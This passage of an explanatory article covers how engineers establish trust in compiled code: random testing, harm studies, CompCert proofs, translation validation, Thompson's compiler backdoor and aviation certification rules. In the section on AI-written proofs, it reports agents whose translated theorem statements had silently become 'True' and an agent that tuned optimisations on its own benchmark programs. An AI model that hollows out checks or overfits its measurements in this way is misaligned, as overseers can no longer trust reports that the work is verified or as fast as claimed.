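the shortcut is wrong, because 0 is not less than −3. LLVM checked this, but it compared the two numbers as if neither could be negative, and in that form −3 becomes a huge positive number. It dropped the first question, so the program gave the wrong answer whenever x was 0.

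Programmers often suspect the optimiser when a program misbehaves and switch it off. This does not avoid every compiler bug, as 11 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared with optimisation off.

Adding 10,000 random programs from Csmith to the developers' own test suites raised the share of compiler lines exercised from 75.13 to 75.58 percent in GCC and from 74.54 to 74.69 percent in LLVM. Yet Csmith had found dozens of bugs that the suites had missed. The existing tests had presumably run most of the faulty lines already, but with values or in combinations that did not expose the bugs. A high share of exercised lines is therefore weak evidence that a compiler is correct.

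The team also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages have a machine-checked proof that they preserve a program's meaning. They found six wrong-code bugs in a part the proof did not cover, and two other bugs that made the compiler produce an instruction with a number too large for its field, which the next tool in the chain rejected. After the developers extended the proof, the team spent six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong-code errors, the best result of any compiler in the study.

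The team roughly estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. Inspecting the object code of a single large application would easily cost more and would help only that application's owner.

### Later methods, including AI models

A tester using Csmith compiles one program with different compilers or with different settings of the same compiler. In 2014 Le and colleagues introduced a method that varies the program instead. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which starts from an existing program and a particular input. For example, a payroll program might add overtime pay for anyone who works more than 40 hours. If the input is an employee with 38 hours, the overtime statement never runs. A tester can delete it, compile the program again, and expect the same pay for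 that employee. If the pay changes, the compiler has compiled one of the two versions incorrectly.

The deleted statement has no effect for this input, but the compiler has no information about which input the program will receive, so removing the statement changes which optimizations its analysis allows in the surrounding code. By 2019 this method and its successors had found more than 1,600 bugs in GCC and LLVM, about 550 of them wrong-code bugs.

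These numbers are large partly because compilers are large and change constantly. Developers fixed about 150 bugs a month in LLVM alone, according to the slides *Compiler Fuzzing* (2019) by Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues surveyed the bug reports for GCC and LLVM in 2016 and described the bugs, but Marcozzi and colleagues point out that the survey did not cover how much the bugs found by random testing affect real programs.

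Csmith now finds far fewer bugs. *FunFuzz* (2026) cites earlier work in which Csmith struggled to find new defects in the latest versions of GCC and Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM. The compilers may have improved, or they may have become tuned to Csmith, as Univac's Pascal compiler did to its public suite. The 2011 version of Csmith never generated text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves, so developers could fix every bug it found and still leave many in how their compilers handle these features.

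Researchers have since turned to AI models for more varied programs. In *FunFuzz*, a language model writes the test programs and feedback from earlier tests guides the search. *ClozeMaster* (2026) blanks out parts of real Rust programs and has a model fill the gaps. Past bug reports are another source of material, since they contain code that has already broken a compiler. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) uses models to extract features from old GCC and LLVM reports and combine them into new programs. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) uses such reports to find ways to alter existing tests.

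A language model is not bound by Csmith's safety rules, so if two compilers disagree about a program it wrote, the program itself may be at fault. Both *FunFuzz* and *FeatureFuzz* collect crashes, which avoid this problem because a compiler should not crash on any input. But programmers notice crashes anyway, and for silent errors the older, more careful methods still provide better evidence.

### How often the bugs do harm

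People at talks about random testing often ask whether the compiler bugs exposed by such strange programs matter. The Shape of Code blog post *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* (2020) explains that they might not, because generated code differs greatly from what people write and so exercises parts of the compiler that ordinary programs seldom reach. But a rare error in a bank's software may still be expensive.

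Marcozzi and colleagues tried to measure the harm done by compiler bugs. They chose 45 wrong-code bugs that developers had fixed in LLVM: 27 found by random testing, 10 reported by users, and 8 found by Alive, a tool that tries to prove small optimisations correct. For each bug, they took the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix. They then used both versions to compile 309 software packages, which included the Apache web server and totalled about 10 million lines. Where the object code differed, they ran the package's own tests on both builds.

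| | Random testing | Users' reports | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| Successful package builds | 8,284 | 3,070 | 2,472 |
| Builds with different object code | 477 | 56 | 172 |
| Builds that failed a test because of the bug | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Of nearly 14,000 builds, two failed a test because of a compiler bug, one of the command shell zsh and one of the database leveldb. Object code that changed when a bug was fixed had not necessarily been wrong, because developers often fix a bug by disabling a whole class of optimizations, including valid ones. For one bug, the researchers examined all 52 affected functions by hand and thought that none of them could fail.

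Each bug reported by users had damaged at least one real program, but these bugs changed the object code of only 2 percent of the builds, a smaller share than the bugs found by random testing. A bug can therefore be serious for the person who reports it and have little effect on anyone else.

The package tests probably missed some failures. In the 39 packages where the researchers could measure it, the typical test suite ran slightly under half of the program's statements, and about 13 percent of the test runs could not take place. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on SQLite, a database whose tests run more than 98 percent of its statements. They found one more failure, which occurred because the compiler had mistranslated the code that carries out the test, not the database itself. The study also did not examine effects on security.

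Two failures are too few for a precise rate, but they allow a rough estimate. The packages came from Debian, a software collection with more than 30,000 of them. If the rate held throughout Debian, an average wrong-code bug would make a test fail in about four packages. The owner of any one package therefore has little reason to worry, and compilers can contain many wrong-code bugs without most programmers ever knowingly encountering one. Together, though, hundreds of such bugs would break a good deal of software.

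For most programs, then, it makes sense not to read object code. But where a single failure could kill someone, Marcozzi and colleagues consider intensive random testing of the compiler a basic requirement, and aviation authorities demand further checks.

### Trust from shared use

Users encounter so few compiler bugs partly because other users have encountered them first. Suppose a compiler mistranslates one program in a million. A company that compiles 1,000 programs has about a one in 1,000 chance of encountering the bug, which is too small to justify searching for it. But a million such companies compile a billion programs and encounter the bug about 1,000 times. If only one case in 100 leads to a report, the developers receive about ten reports, and one correction then protects everyone who installs it. IBM's first FORTRAN customers found bugs for one another in this way in 1957.

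Random testing finds some of the same bugs that users encounter. Yang and colleagues counted eight reports of wrong-code bugs from application programmers that the compiler developers marked as duplicates of bugs Csmith had already found. This is a low estimate because it includes only the cases that developers explicitly labelled as duplicates.

The main difficulty is recognising the bug. A programmer who gets wrong results will usually, and reasonably, suspect the program first. Even after tracing the fault to the compiler, the programmer has to cut the program down to a few lines that obviously go wrong, because compiler developers will not search through a large application. Many people presumably rewrite the offending line without reporting the bug, so the next user meets it too. Programs that come with good tests make compiler bugs easier to detect. In Marcozzi and colleagues' study,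 one package ran its tests automatically as part of the build, so the faulty compiler made the build fail without anyone having to look at the object code.

Shared use of a compiler also gives the most protection to people whose programs resemble everyone else's. Yang and colleagues warn that people who write operating systems, use unusual compiler settings or generate their C code automatically can run into bugs quite often. The developers of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, stated on their website that most problems with compiling it came from compilers. Seyfer had observed in 1982 that new users of a compiler reported different problems from old users, because developers had already fixed the ones that old users tended to run into.

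GCC and LLVM have so many users that even a rare bug is likely to reach someone who reports it. A 4GL or CASE vendor with a few hundred customers might wait years for a second report of the same fault, and the first customer to encounter it would have had to prove that the product was at fault.

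## Proof that a compiler preserves meaning

The strongest reason for not reading generated code is a mathematical proof that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates. With such a proof, nobody needs to check the compiler's output for translation errors, even if the program is unusual and the compiler has few users. Testing and heavy use make wrong-code bugs rare, but a program unlike any compiled before may still trigger one.

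The proof matters most to people who have already proved something about their source code. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, notes that tests of ordinary software run the compiled program, so they can expose the compiler's errors as well as the programmer's. Proofs and similar formal checks nearly always apply to the source, so a compiler bug that produces wrong code can invalidate their guarantees for the compiled program. Makers of safety-critical software sometimes guarded against this by turning off all optimisation and reviewing the compiled code by hand, which Leroy considered costly and incomplete.

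### What counts as the same meaning

Leroy defines a program's meaning as its observable behaviour, which is the sequence of its inputs and outputs and whether it stops, runs for ever or "goes wrong", for example by reading outside the bounds of an array. Changes to the registers along the way are not part of this behaviour.

It would be too strict to demand that source and compiled code have exactly the same behaviours. C leaves some choices, such as the order of evaluation, to the compiler. A compiler may also drop a division whose result the program never uses. The source would go wrong if the divisor were zero, and the compiled program would not. Leroy's definition therefore runs in one direction. Write S ⇓ B for "program S can show behaviour B", and let C be the compiled version of S. The compiler preserves meaning if

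S never goes wrong ⟹ (for every B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

A compiler preserves meaning if every observable behaviour of the object code is one that the source allows. Anything true of all the source's behaviours is then also true of the object code's. If an engineer has proved that the source code of a pump controller never opens two valves at once, the compiled controller never does so either.

The definition guarantees nothing about a program that can go wrong. It also leaves out timing, which matters in cryptography because an attacker may be able to work out a password from small differences in how long a program takes. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a post by a security company, notes that until very recently programmers had no good way to make a compiler keep running times constant. The definition also allows a compiler to reject programs. Leroy remarks that a compiler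 that rejected every program would satisfy the definition, although it would be useless.

### Proving the compiler once

The first proof that a compiler was correct, published in 1967, covered only arithmetic expressions. Leroy's CompCert translates a large subset of C into assembly code, originally for the PowerPC processor, which was popular in aircraft. He wrote most of it in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant, which is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small component called the kernel checks every step of the proofs.

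CompCert works in 14 passes, each making a modest change to the program. For each pass, the proof matches states of the old program with states of the new one. It then shows that whenever the old program takes a step, the new one can take steps with the same inputs and outputs and reach a matching state. So if the two programs start in matching states, their behaviour matches for the whole run. If every pass preserves the program's meaning, the whole compilation does too.

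The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The code that does the compiling makes up 14 percent of those lines and the correctness proof 76 percent, so each line of compiler code needed more than five lines of proof. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran 12 percent slower than code from GCC at its second optimisation level.

### Checking each translation

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, objected that even a minor change to a compiler means redoing its proof, which tends to freeze the design. They proposed checking each translation after it is made instead of proving the compiler correct. An analyser compares the source with the output and produces either a proof that they agree or a counterexample, a case in which they behave differently. A separate checker then checks the proof. Because the final result depends on this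 checker, they kept it simple enough to verify almost by reading it.

Their example was a code generator that turned SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. One small SIGNAL program reads a number, counts down to 1 and reads the next, so the inputs 3 and 5 give 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The generated C takes several steps for each step of the source, so the method compares the two programs only at one line near the end of each round, where their variables should agree.

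No method can decide in every case whether two programs mean the same thing, so a validator will sometimes reject a correct translation, and somebody then has to find out why.

The two approaches also work well together. A processor has only a few registers, and a compiler must decide which values to keep in them. Two values that the program needs at the same time must not share a register. Checking an arrangement is much easier than finding a good one, so CompCert leaves the search to unproved code and passes the result to a proved checker, which stops the compilation if it finds a clash.

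### One translation by hand

Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, give a C function for the average of two whole numbers, neither of them negative:

`uint avg (uint i, uint j) { return (i + j) / 2; }`

GCC turned it into three instructions for an ARM processor:

```
add r0, r1, r0
lsr r0, r0, #1
bx  lr
```

By convention, register r0 holds i and r1 holds j at the start, and r0 holds the result at the end. The first instruction puts j + i into r0. The second shifts the binary digits in r0 one place to the right and fills the empty leftmost place with a zero. The last returns to the caller.

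A validator has to show that (i + j) / 2 equals (j + i) shifted right by one place, for all 32-bit numbers. The order of addition makes no difference, and both C and the processor wrap around to zero when a sum passes the largest 32-bit number. Shifting right halves a number and drops the remainder, as C's division does. For example, shifting 15 (1111 in binary) gives 7 (111). The two expressions are always equal, so the validator accepts the translation.

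Suppose the compiler had used ARM's other right shift, which copies the leftmost digit instead of filling with zero. Tests with small numbers would pass, but for i = 2,147,483,648 and j = 0, the source gives 1,073,741,824 and the instructions give 3,221,225,472. The validator would report that pair as a counterexample.

Suppose someone wants to prove that a small compiler translates every program correctly. The proof must hold for programs that nobody has written yet, so they examine the compiler's rules rather than its translation of avg. To translate a sum, the compiler generates code for the left part, code for the right part and an add instruction. Assuming that the code for each part leaves the correct value in its own register without disturbing the other, they show that the add produces the correct sum. They also show that replacing division by 2, 4 or 8 with a shift of one, two or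 three places is right for every number. Every formula is built from smaller ones, down to single variables, so these arguments cover sums and divisions of any length, including those in avg, without anyone looking at its three instructions.

Sewell and colleagues also print a function for the average of eight numbers. The C code divides the sum by 2, but the machine code below it shifts by three places, which divides by 8. This is presumably a slip in preparing the paper. A validator would immediately reject the pair for this mismatch, which a human reader can easily miss.

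### The seL4 kernel

Sewell and colleagues applied validation to seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 9,500 lines of C. Earlier work had proved that the C code meets its specification, in more than 200,000 lines of proof. That left GCC as a weak link. They considered using CompCert, but its formal definition of C differed from the one in the seL4 proofs, especially where operating system code deliberately breaks the C standard. So they checked GCC's output instead, at two levels of optimisation:

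| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Nearly all the abandoned functions contained direct hardware operations, which the earlier seL4 proofs had also left out. Most of the failures at level 2 occurred because GCC had rearranged a loop so much that the tool could not match it with the source, so they are not evidence of wrong code. Compiling at level 1 allows a more complete proof but makes seL4 15 to 20 percent slower.

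The researchers found no compiler errors, only small mismatches between how GCC interprets C and how the proofs do. The seL4 team had already worked around the compiler defects it knew of. The check proved that no others affected these functions, which had until then been only a reasonable belief. It took about an hour of computing at level 1, plus six to eight hours to translate the machine code into logic, and nobody had to read the 11,736 instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, others have since developed a version for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

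### What remains to be trusted

Neither method removes all need for trust. Specialists use the term "trusted computing base" for whatever a proof still depends on, and *QED at Large* (2020) traces the term to work on computer security in 1981.

Leroy thought the formal definitions of the languages were the most delicate part. If CompCert's definition of C differs from what programmers mean by C, the proof is still sound but is about a slightly different language. The definition took about 1,100 lines of Coq, few enough for experts to review. The seL4 check partly avoids the problem by using the same definition of C as the proofs about the source, so that definition need not match the C standard.

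The unproved parts are a better-documented source of bugs. In Leroy's original version, they included the parser, which reads the C text, and the assembler and linker, which produce the final executable. The wrong-code bugs that Csmith found in CompCert were in an unproved part. The developers of a nuclear safety platform strictly avoid CompCert extensions that lack a proof, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). A check can also leave out the object code. The tool in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) checks generated C code but relies on Clang to interpret it, so users must make sure that their own compiler and settings do not change its meaning.

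The proof checker, Coq, could be wrong too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) cites an estimate of one critical bug a year in Coq. One such bug let users prove a false statement by defining a type with more than 255 alternatives. But an accidental mistake would have to trigger a bug like this, look harmless in the text and cause errors too rare for tests to find. Monniaux and Boulmé consider that highly unlikely.

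Every such proof also relies on a model of the processor. Researchers had tested the ARM model behind the seL4 work extensively against real chips, but a defective chip can still run correct code wrongly. A program can also run out of memory. The theorem in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), about a language for systems software, guarantees identical inputs and outputs only if the program has enough stack space, the memory it uses for function calls.

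Finally, the source may not do what people want. The avg function returns 0 for 4,294,967,295 and 1 because their sum wraps around to zero, but the true average is 2,147,483,648. Both methods would correctly accept the translation, since the object code has the same error as the source.

### A compromised compiler

The errors described so far were accidental, but in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a deliberate attack that source review cannot reveal. An attacker alters a compiler so that any login program it compiles accepts a secret password. The attacker also makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles its own source code. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes the alterations from the source. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler then finds nothing wrong, but each new compiler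 built with the altered one still contains the attack.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered with a test that uses a second, independent compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the independent compiler.
2. Use the compiler this produces to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect executable.

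The compiler from step 1 will contain different instructions from the suspect one, because a different compiler built it. But if the suspect has not been tampered with, both have the same meaning, so they must produce the same output from the same source. If compilation is repeatable, a difference in output means that something is wrong. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant a matching trick in the independent compiler as well. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

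A proof about a compiler's source does not defeat Thompson's attack either, because users of CompCert run an executable produced by another compiler, one for the language OCaml. The seL4 check protects better against the attack because it examines the finished machine code. If GCC had inserted malicious code into one of the proved functions, the comparison would have failed, unless the attacker had also tampered with the checking tools.

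### AI-written proofs of compilers

Since early 2026, AI models have greatly reduced the work of proving compilers correct. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, an AI coding agent, proved one pass of the CertiCoq compiler correct for programs that terminate. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. Human experts had spent several months on a closely related proof, which the agent used as a template.

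In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the whole verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant. One person directed many AI agents for about six weeks, and the agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Only three of this person's 1,071 messages suggested a technical solution.

The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. An audit by other agents then found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True". Lean had accepted these files because "True" is a valid statement with a trivial proof. Without the audit, agents could have proved more than a thousand statements that had nothing to do with the compiler. Review and repair of this kind used about 59 percent of the project's recorded AI processing. The auditors could compare each statement with the original in Rocq, which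 would be impossible for a new compiler.

These agents also weaken Pnueli and colleagues' objection that proof freezes a compiler's design. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the Lean version. The agent built 106 variants with proofs, and programs compiled with the best one ran in 11.7 percent less time than with the original CompCert. The agent tuned its changes on the programs used to measure them, so the gain may be smaller on other programs. Compiling also took about twice as long.

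Testing remains useful even for compilers with proofs. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested Axon, a verified compiler written entirely by a coding agent under human supervision. One test ran short random instruction sequences both on a real processor and in the processor model that the proofs rely on. Across all the tests, most random inputs at first exposed a defect or made Axon's proved checker reject an optimisation. A rejection is harmless because the compiler continues without that optimisation, but an error in the processor model can lead to wrong results despite the proof. A small number of repairs eliminated all the problems found.

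A commentary on Leroy's paper in Communications of the ACM predicted that critical software would come to rely on machine-checked proof "instead of human audits". This is starting to happen for compiled code and the proofs themselves. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one researcher directed AI agents to build everything from application code, through a verified compiler, to a processor design sent for manufacture. No human reviewed any of the proofs, and the researcher focused on designs, decisions and the statements to be proved.

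Proof thus removes the need to read a compiler's output, but people still have to read the source and the specification. Tools can take over some of the work on the source too. In the language Dafny, programmers write a specification alongside the code, and a tool checks the code against it. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) adds proofs for both the checking and the compiling. If the programmer who wrote avg had specified the true average for all inputs, the check would have failed because of large numbers. But if the programmer had copied the formula (i + j) / 2 into the specification, with the same wraparound, every proof would have succeeded.

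## What aviation and nuclear rules require of generated code

Aircraft and nuclear plants depended on compiled code long before anyone had proved a practical compiler correct, so their regulators had to decide who should check the compiler's output. They wrote rules for this checking, which most of the software industry leaves to habit.

The main document in aviation is DO-178, which the US standards body RTCA publishes and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from December 2011. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the standard in *AC 20-115D*, its guidance on airborne software, as a set of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and evidence that they have been satisfied. The FAA does not require companies to use the standard, but those that do must follow it in all applicable respects.

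The standard grades software by the harm a failure could do. Level A, the highest, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as flight controls. At every level, engineers write and run tests based on the requirements. From Level C upwards, they also measure how much of the program the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, every decision must also come out both ways. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. Level A code must also be verified by people who did not write it.

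Engineers may measure all this on the source code, which is much easier than measuring it on the object code. But that works only if the two have the same structure, and compilers sometimes add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source.

### Object code with no source statement behind it

For Level A software, DO-178B and DO-178C both require additional verification of object code that engineers cannot trace directly to source statements. Their example is an array-bounds check. Suppose a program in Ada keeps ten temperature readings in a table and fetches one of them:

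`T := Temp (I);`

The compiler may add instructions before the fetch that amount to "if I is less than 1 or greater than 10, go to the error routine". A single test with I = 4 runs the whole source statement, so the source looks fully tested. But that test never takes the jump to the error routine, and someone reading the source may not know the jump exists.

The added code has to be correct, but the tests do not have to run it. In *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a white paper from the testing company LDRA, Morton suggests that it would be better to design the software so that a bad index is impossible and the error routine can never run. Engineers have to confirm that the compiler used the right limits and compared the right variable with them.

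If the compiler had written 9 instead of 10, the program would stop on a valid reading, and any test that fetched the tenth reading would expose the mistake. If it had written 11, every ordinary test would pass. The error would matter only if another fault set I to 11, because the check would then let the program read whatever was next in memory. Requirements-based tests are unlikely to catch a check that is too lenient, so someone has to inspect the object code or write a test specifically for it.

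Engineers did not always do this work. DO-178B put the requirement in its body text but not in the tables of objectives at the back, and Morton refers to "instances of industry resistance" to it. DO-178C added the requirement to the tables and extended it to code added by linkers or "other means". The written rule is therefore better evidence of what regulators thought necessary than of what companies did between 1992 and 2011.

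### Finding the added code

Engineers can look for untraceable code in the finished program, or they can study small compiled samples of every language feature the program uses. In a 2002 position paper, a group of certification authorities accepted manual review of a complete program and allowed reviewers to read assembly listings instead of raw object code. Morton reports that sampling is more common.

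AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) shows what sampling involves. AdaCore, which sells an Ada compiler, went through the language's reference manual and wrote 344 code samples for one version of its compiler and one type of processor. It compiled them and compared each assembly listing with its source, looking especially for unexpected jumps and calls to outside routines. The study is 545 pages long.

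One sample contains a single statement, which returns the remainder when A is divided by B:

`return A rem B;`

The compiler turned it into eight instructions (the explanations on the right are added here):

```
      cmpwi r4,-1      compare B with -1
      beq   L3         if equal, go to L3
      divw  r9,r3,r4   divide A by B
      mullw r4,r9,r4   multiply the result by B
      subf  r3,r4,r3   subtract that from A
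      blr              return
L3:   li    r3,0       the answer is 0
      blr              return
```

The object code contains a decision that the source does not, because dividing the lowest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, by −1 gives a number above the highest, 2,147,483,647. When B is −1, the object code skips the division and returns zero, which is the correct remainder for any A. A test with 83 and 13 would cover the whole source statement but leave the last two instructions untested.

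AdaCore wrote down what the added code should do and tested it with six pairs of numbers, two of which had B = −1. All the tests passed, and together they ran all eight instructions. AdaCore did similar work for 48 cases of untraceable code and found no errors.

The people who do this work make mistakes too. Ada has a second remainder operator, `mod`, which treats negative numbers differently. The compiler turned it into 22 instructions. For a positive x and a negative y, AdaCore's written requirement defines x mod y as y − (x mod −y). With x = 83 and y = −13, this gives −13 − 5 = −18. The correct answer is −8, which is both the expected result in the test and the value the compiled code returns. The requirement has the wrong sign, but the study still concludes that the code "corresponds to its requirements". AdaCore issued the document as an example and warned against using it to certify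 a critical system, so the mistake did no harm. But it shows that an engineer can complete every step of the procedure without noticing that the requirement is inconsistent with the test.

The results apply only to that compiler version with those settings. AdaCore had switched off Ada's run-time checks, so the study does not cover the bounds check, which is the standard's example. A customer who switched the checks on would have to analyse them separately. According to Morton, companies often give this dependence on a particular compiler version as a reason not to update, even when there are good reasons to do so.

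Sampling also assumes that the compiler treats a feature the same way wherever it appears. Only 11 of AdaCore's samples combined several features. Those 11 revealed no new kinds of untraceable code, but random testing has shown that compilers often go wrong on unusual combinations.

The alternative is to have a tool examine the whole program. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015), in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, describe one that they developed for an Airbus control system. Verified Systems International's *RTT-STO Product Whitepaper* (2016), from the company that sells the tool, explains its four analyses:

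1. It compares the branches in the source with those in the object code.
2. It looks for hidden calls to library routines. A 32-bit processor cannot divide 64-bit numbers directly, for instance, so the compiler may call a routine that contains branches of its own.
3. It checks that the compiler has set aside the right amount of memory for each variable.
4. It traces every instruction that writes to memory back to a source statement.

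The last of these addresses a weakness of testing. A test compares the program's results with the expected ones, but nobody checks that the rest of memory has stayed the same, so an instruction that wrote a stray value to an unrelated location could pass every test.

The tool reports a failure whenever it cannot prove something correct, and engineers then examine those places by hand. Its maker says it automatically proves more than 90 percent of memory accesses correct in typical projects. A program with 10,000 accesses could still leave several hundred for engineers to examine. Certification authorities accepted this procedure for Level A, so a program now does much of the checking that people once did by reading listings.

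Under DO-178C, once a company has successfully verified its software, "the compiler is considered acceptable for that product". This does not amount to general approval of the compiler. The evidence has to come from tests and analyses of the finished software, so a certificate like those the US government issued for COBOL compilers would not be enough.

### Approving a generator instead of checking its output

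Aviation rules also allow tool qualification, in which evidence about a tool replaces checks of its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that the committee behind the standard wanted to encourage automated tools, provided they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced.

The evidence a company needs depends on the level of the aircraft software and on the damage the tool could do. The testing company Rapita Systems gives the five tool qualification levels, of which level 1 is the strictest:

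| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, where its use also replaces other checks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A code generator belongs in the top row. Toom, of the Estonian company IB Krates, compares qualifying a generator for Level A to certifying Level A software itself, and adds that the generator may be much larger than the program that goes into the aircraft. Its developers have to plan the work, write requirements, test against them and document everything to a similar standard. The approval then covers only the system the company sought it for.

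Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues explain in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* that Airbus took this route for its flight control software. Airbus engineers specify most of the software in SCADE, a graphical language in which they connect boxes that stand for operations such as additions, filters and delays. A generator then translates the diagrams into C. SCADE's makers sell one, but Airbus developed its own and qualified it for Level A.

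Because the code generator is qualified, Airbus doesn't have to check after every change that the generated C still matches the diagrams. The qualification covers only the translation from diagrams to C, so engineers still have to check that the diagrams describe the right behaviour, that the object code complies with them, and that the program runs fast enough and works on the aircraft's computer.

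The saving is large because Airbus repeats the translation so often. Bedin França and colleagues write that the team has to code and verify a million-line program, with many of the lines generated, within a few days. At the pace Michael Fagan recommended for inspections in 1976, a team of four would need about 59,000 combined working hours to read a million statements, or more than 30 years of one person's time. No team could do that for each new version, so without qualification the team would realistically have had to check the code faster and presumably less thoroughly.

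Suppliers also qualify generators for less critical software. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports that Thales qualified one at tool level 2 for a Level B aircraft system.

Many generators have no such approval. In *Improving Certification Capability Through Automatic Code Generation* (2004), Audsley, Bate and colleagues found that the commercial ones were largely unqualified. Companies can still use them if they verify the output, although Pothon, a consultant on these standards, warns that this does not earn the same certification credit as qualifying the tool. Such use can be widespread. By some estimates, half of NASA's projects at one time generated at least some of their code from diagrams in Simulink, a commercial tool.

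Pothon discusses qualifying a second code generator together with a checker, so that the main generator does not have to be qualified. If the two generators produce different programs from the same diagram, at least one is suspect. This catches mistakes that only one generator makes, but if the diagram is wrong, both programs will contain the error.

In *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification*, Denney and Fischer considered it infeasible to verify a realistic generator as thoroughly as the code it generates. They proposed that the generator produce evidence with each program for a small trusted component to check. This is close to translation validation for compilers.

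### Why Airbus switched off optimisation

Airbus could qualify its own code generator but not the C compiler that processed the generator's output. It had bought the compiler and did not know its inner workings, so it could not supply the evidence needed for qualification. It therefore had to verify the object code, and reading all of it would have been far too slow and expensive.

The solution was to make the object code repetitive. Each kind of box in the SCADE diagrams corresponds to a short piece of C that engineers wrote by hand, and the generator strings these pieces together. With the compiler's optimisations off, each piece always turns into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. An addition, for example, becomes

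```
lfd  f3, 8(r1)     fetch one number from memory
lfd  f4, 16(r1)    fetch the other
fadd f5, f4, f3    add them
stfd f5, 24(r1)    store the sum in memory
```

Engineers test each code pattern thoroughly. After every compilation, they only need to confirm that each box in the program has produced a pattern they have already tested. In one representative program, about 3,600 diagrams used only 145 kinds of box, so there was far less code to study in detail.

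The FORTRAN group had tried to produce the fastest possible instructions, which baffled people who read them. Airbus gave up speed to get instructions it could recognise. For example, the program writes the sum to memory and fetches it back even if the next box needs it straight away.

CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, offered a way to recover some of that speed, and Airbus tried it twice. The first trial used about 2,500 files. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, describe the second, which used about 3,600 files equivalent to a whole flight control program. The main measure was worst-case execution time, a safe upper limit on how long the software can take. All the figures are changes from the usual compiler without optimisation:

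| | Worst-case time | Code size |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, first trial | −12.0% | −25.7% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimised, first trial | −18.4% | −38.2% |
| CompCert, second trial | −10.6% | −13.8% |

CompCert gained most of this by keeping numbers in the processor's registers. When both inputs of an addition were already there, the compiled code needed only the `fadd` instruction. The usual compiler's full optimisation gave a larger gain, but without a proof that the translation was correct. Airbus had turned optimisation off so that people could check the object code, and had therefore been giving up a reduction of roughly a fifth in worst-case execution time.

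The trials did not immediately change how Airbus verified its software, because optimisation breaks up the fixed patterns of instructions. The same addition might take four instructions in one place and one in another. The researchers proposed to verify the source code with formal methods and rely on CompCert's proof that it translates the code correctly, so that tests of one pattern for each kind of box would hold for all the others. They still had to find out whether the certification authorities would agree, and they thought it would be very hard to qualify the compiler itself.

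Approval came some fifteen years after the first trial and was for another manufacturer's aircraft. The CompCert project's website reports that the compiler was qualified in early 2026 for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, developed the qualification with guidance from Airbus. This was the first time a company could claim certification credit for critical avionics software by using a compiler. According to AbsInt's announcement in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)*, formal verification of the source can now replace certain tests of the object code, though the announcement does not suggest that it can replace all of them.

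### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have their own standards and accept slightly different evidence. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) reports on MTU, a German company whose diesel engines drive emergency generators at nuclear plants. If the grid fails, these generators may have to power the reactor's control and cooling systems. The engine control software follows IEC 60880, an international standard for the most important nuclear safety functions. Part of the software's C code is generated from SCADE diagrams, and the rest is handwritten.

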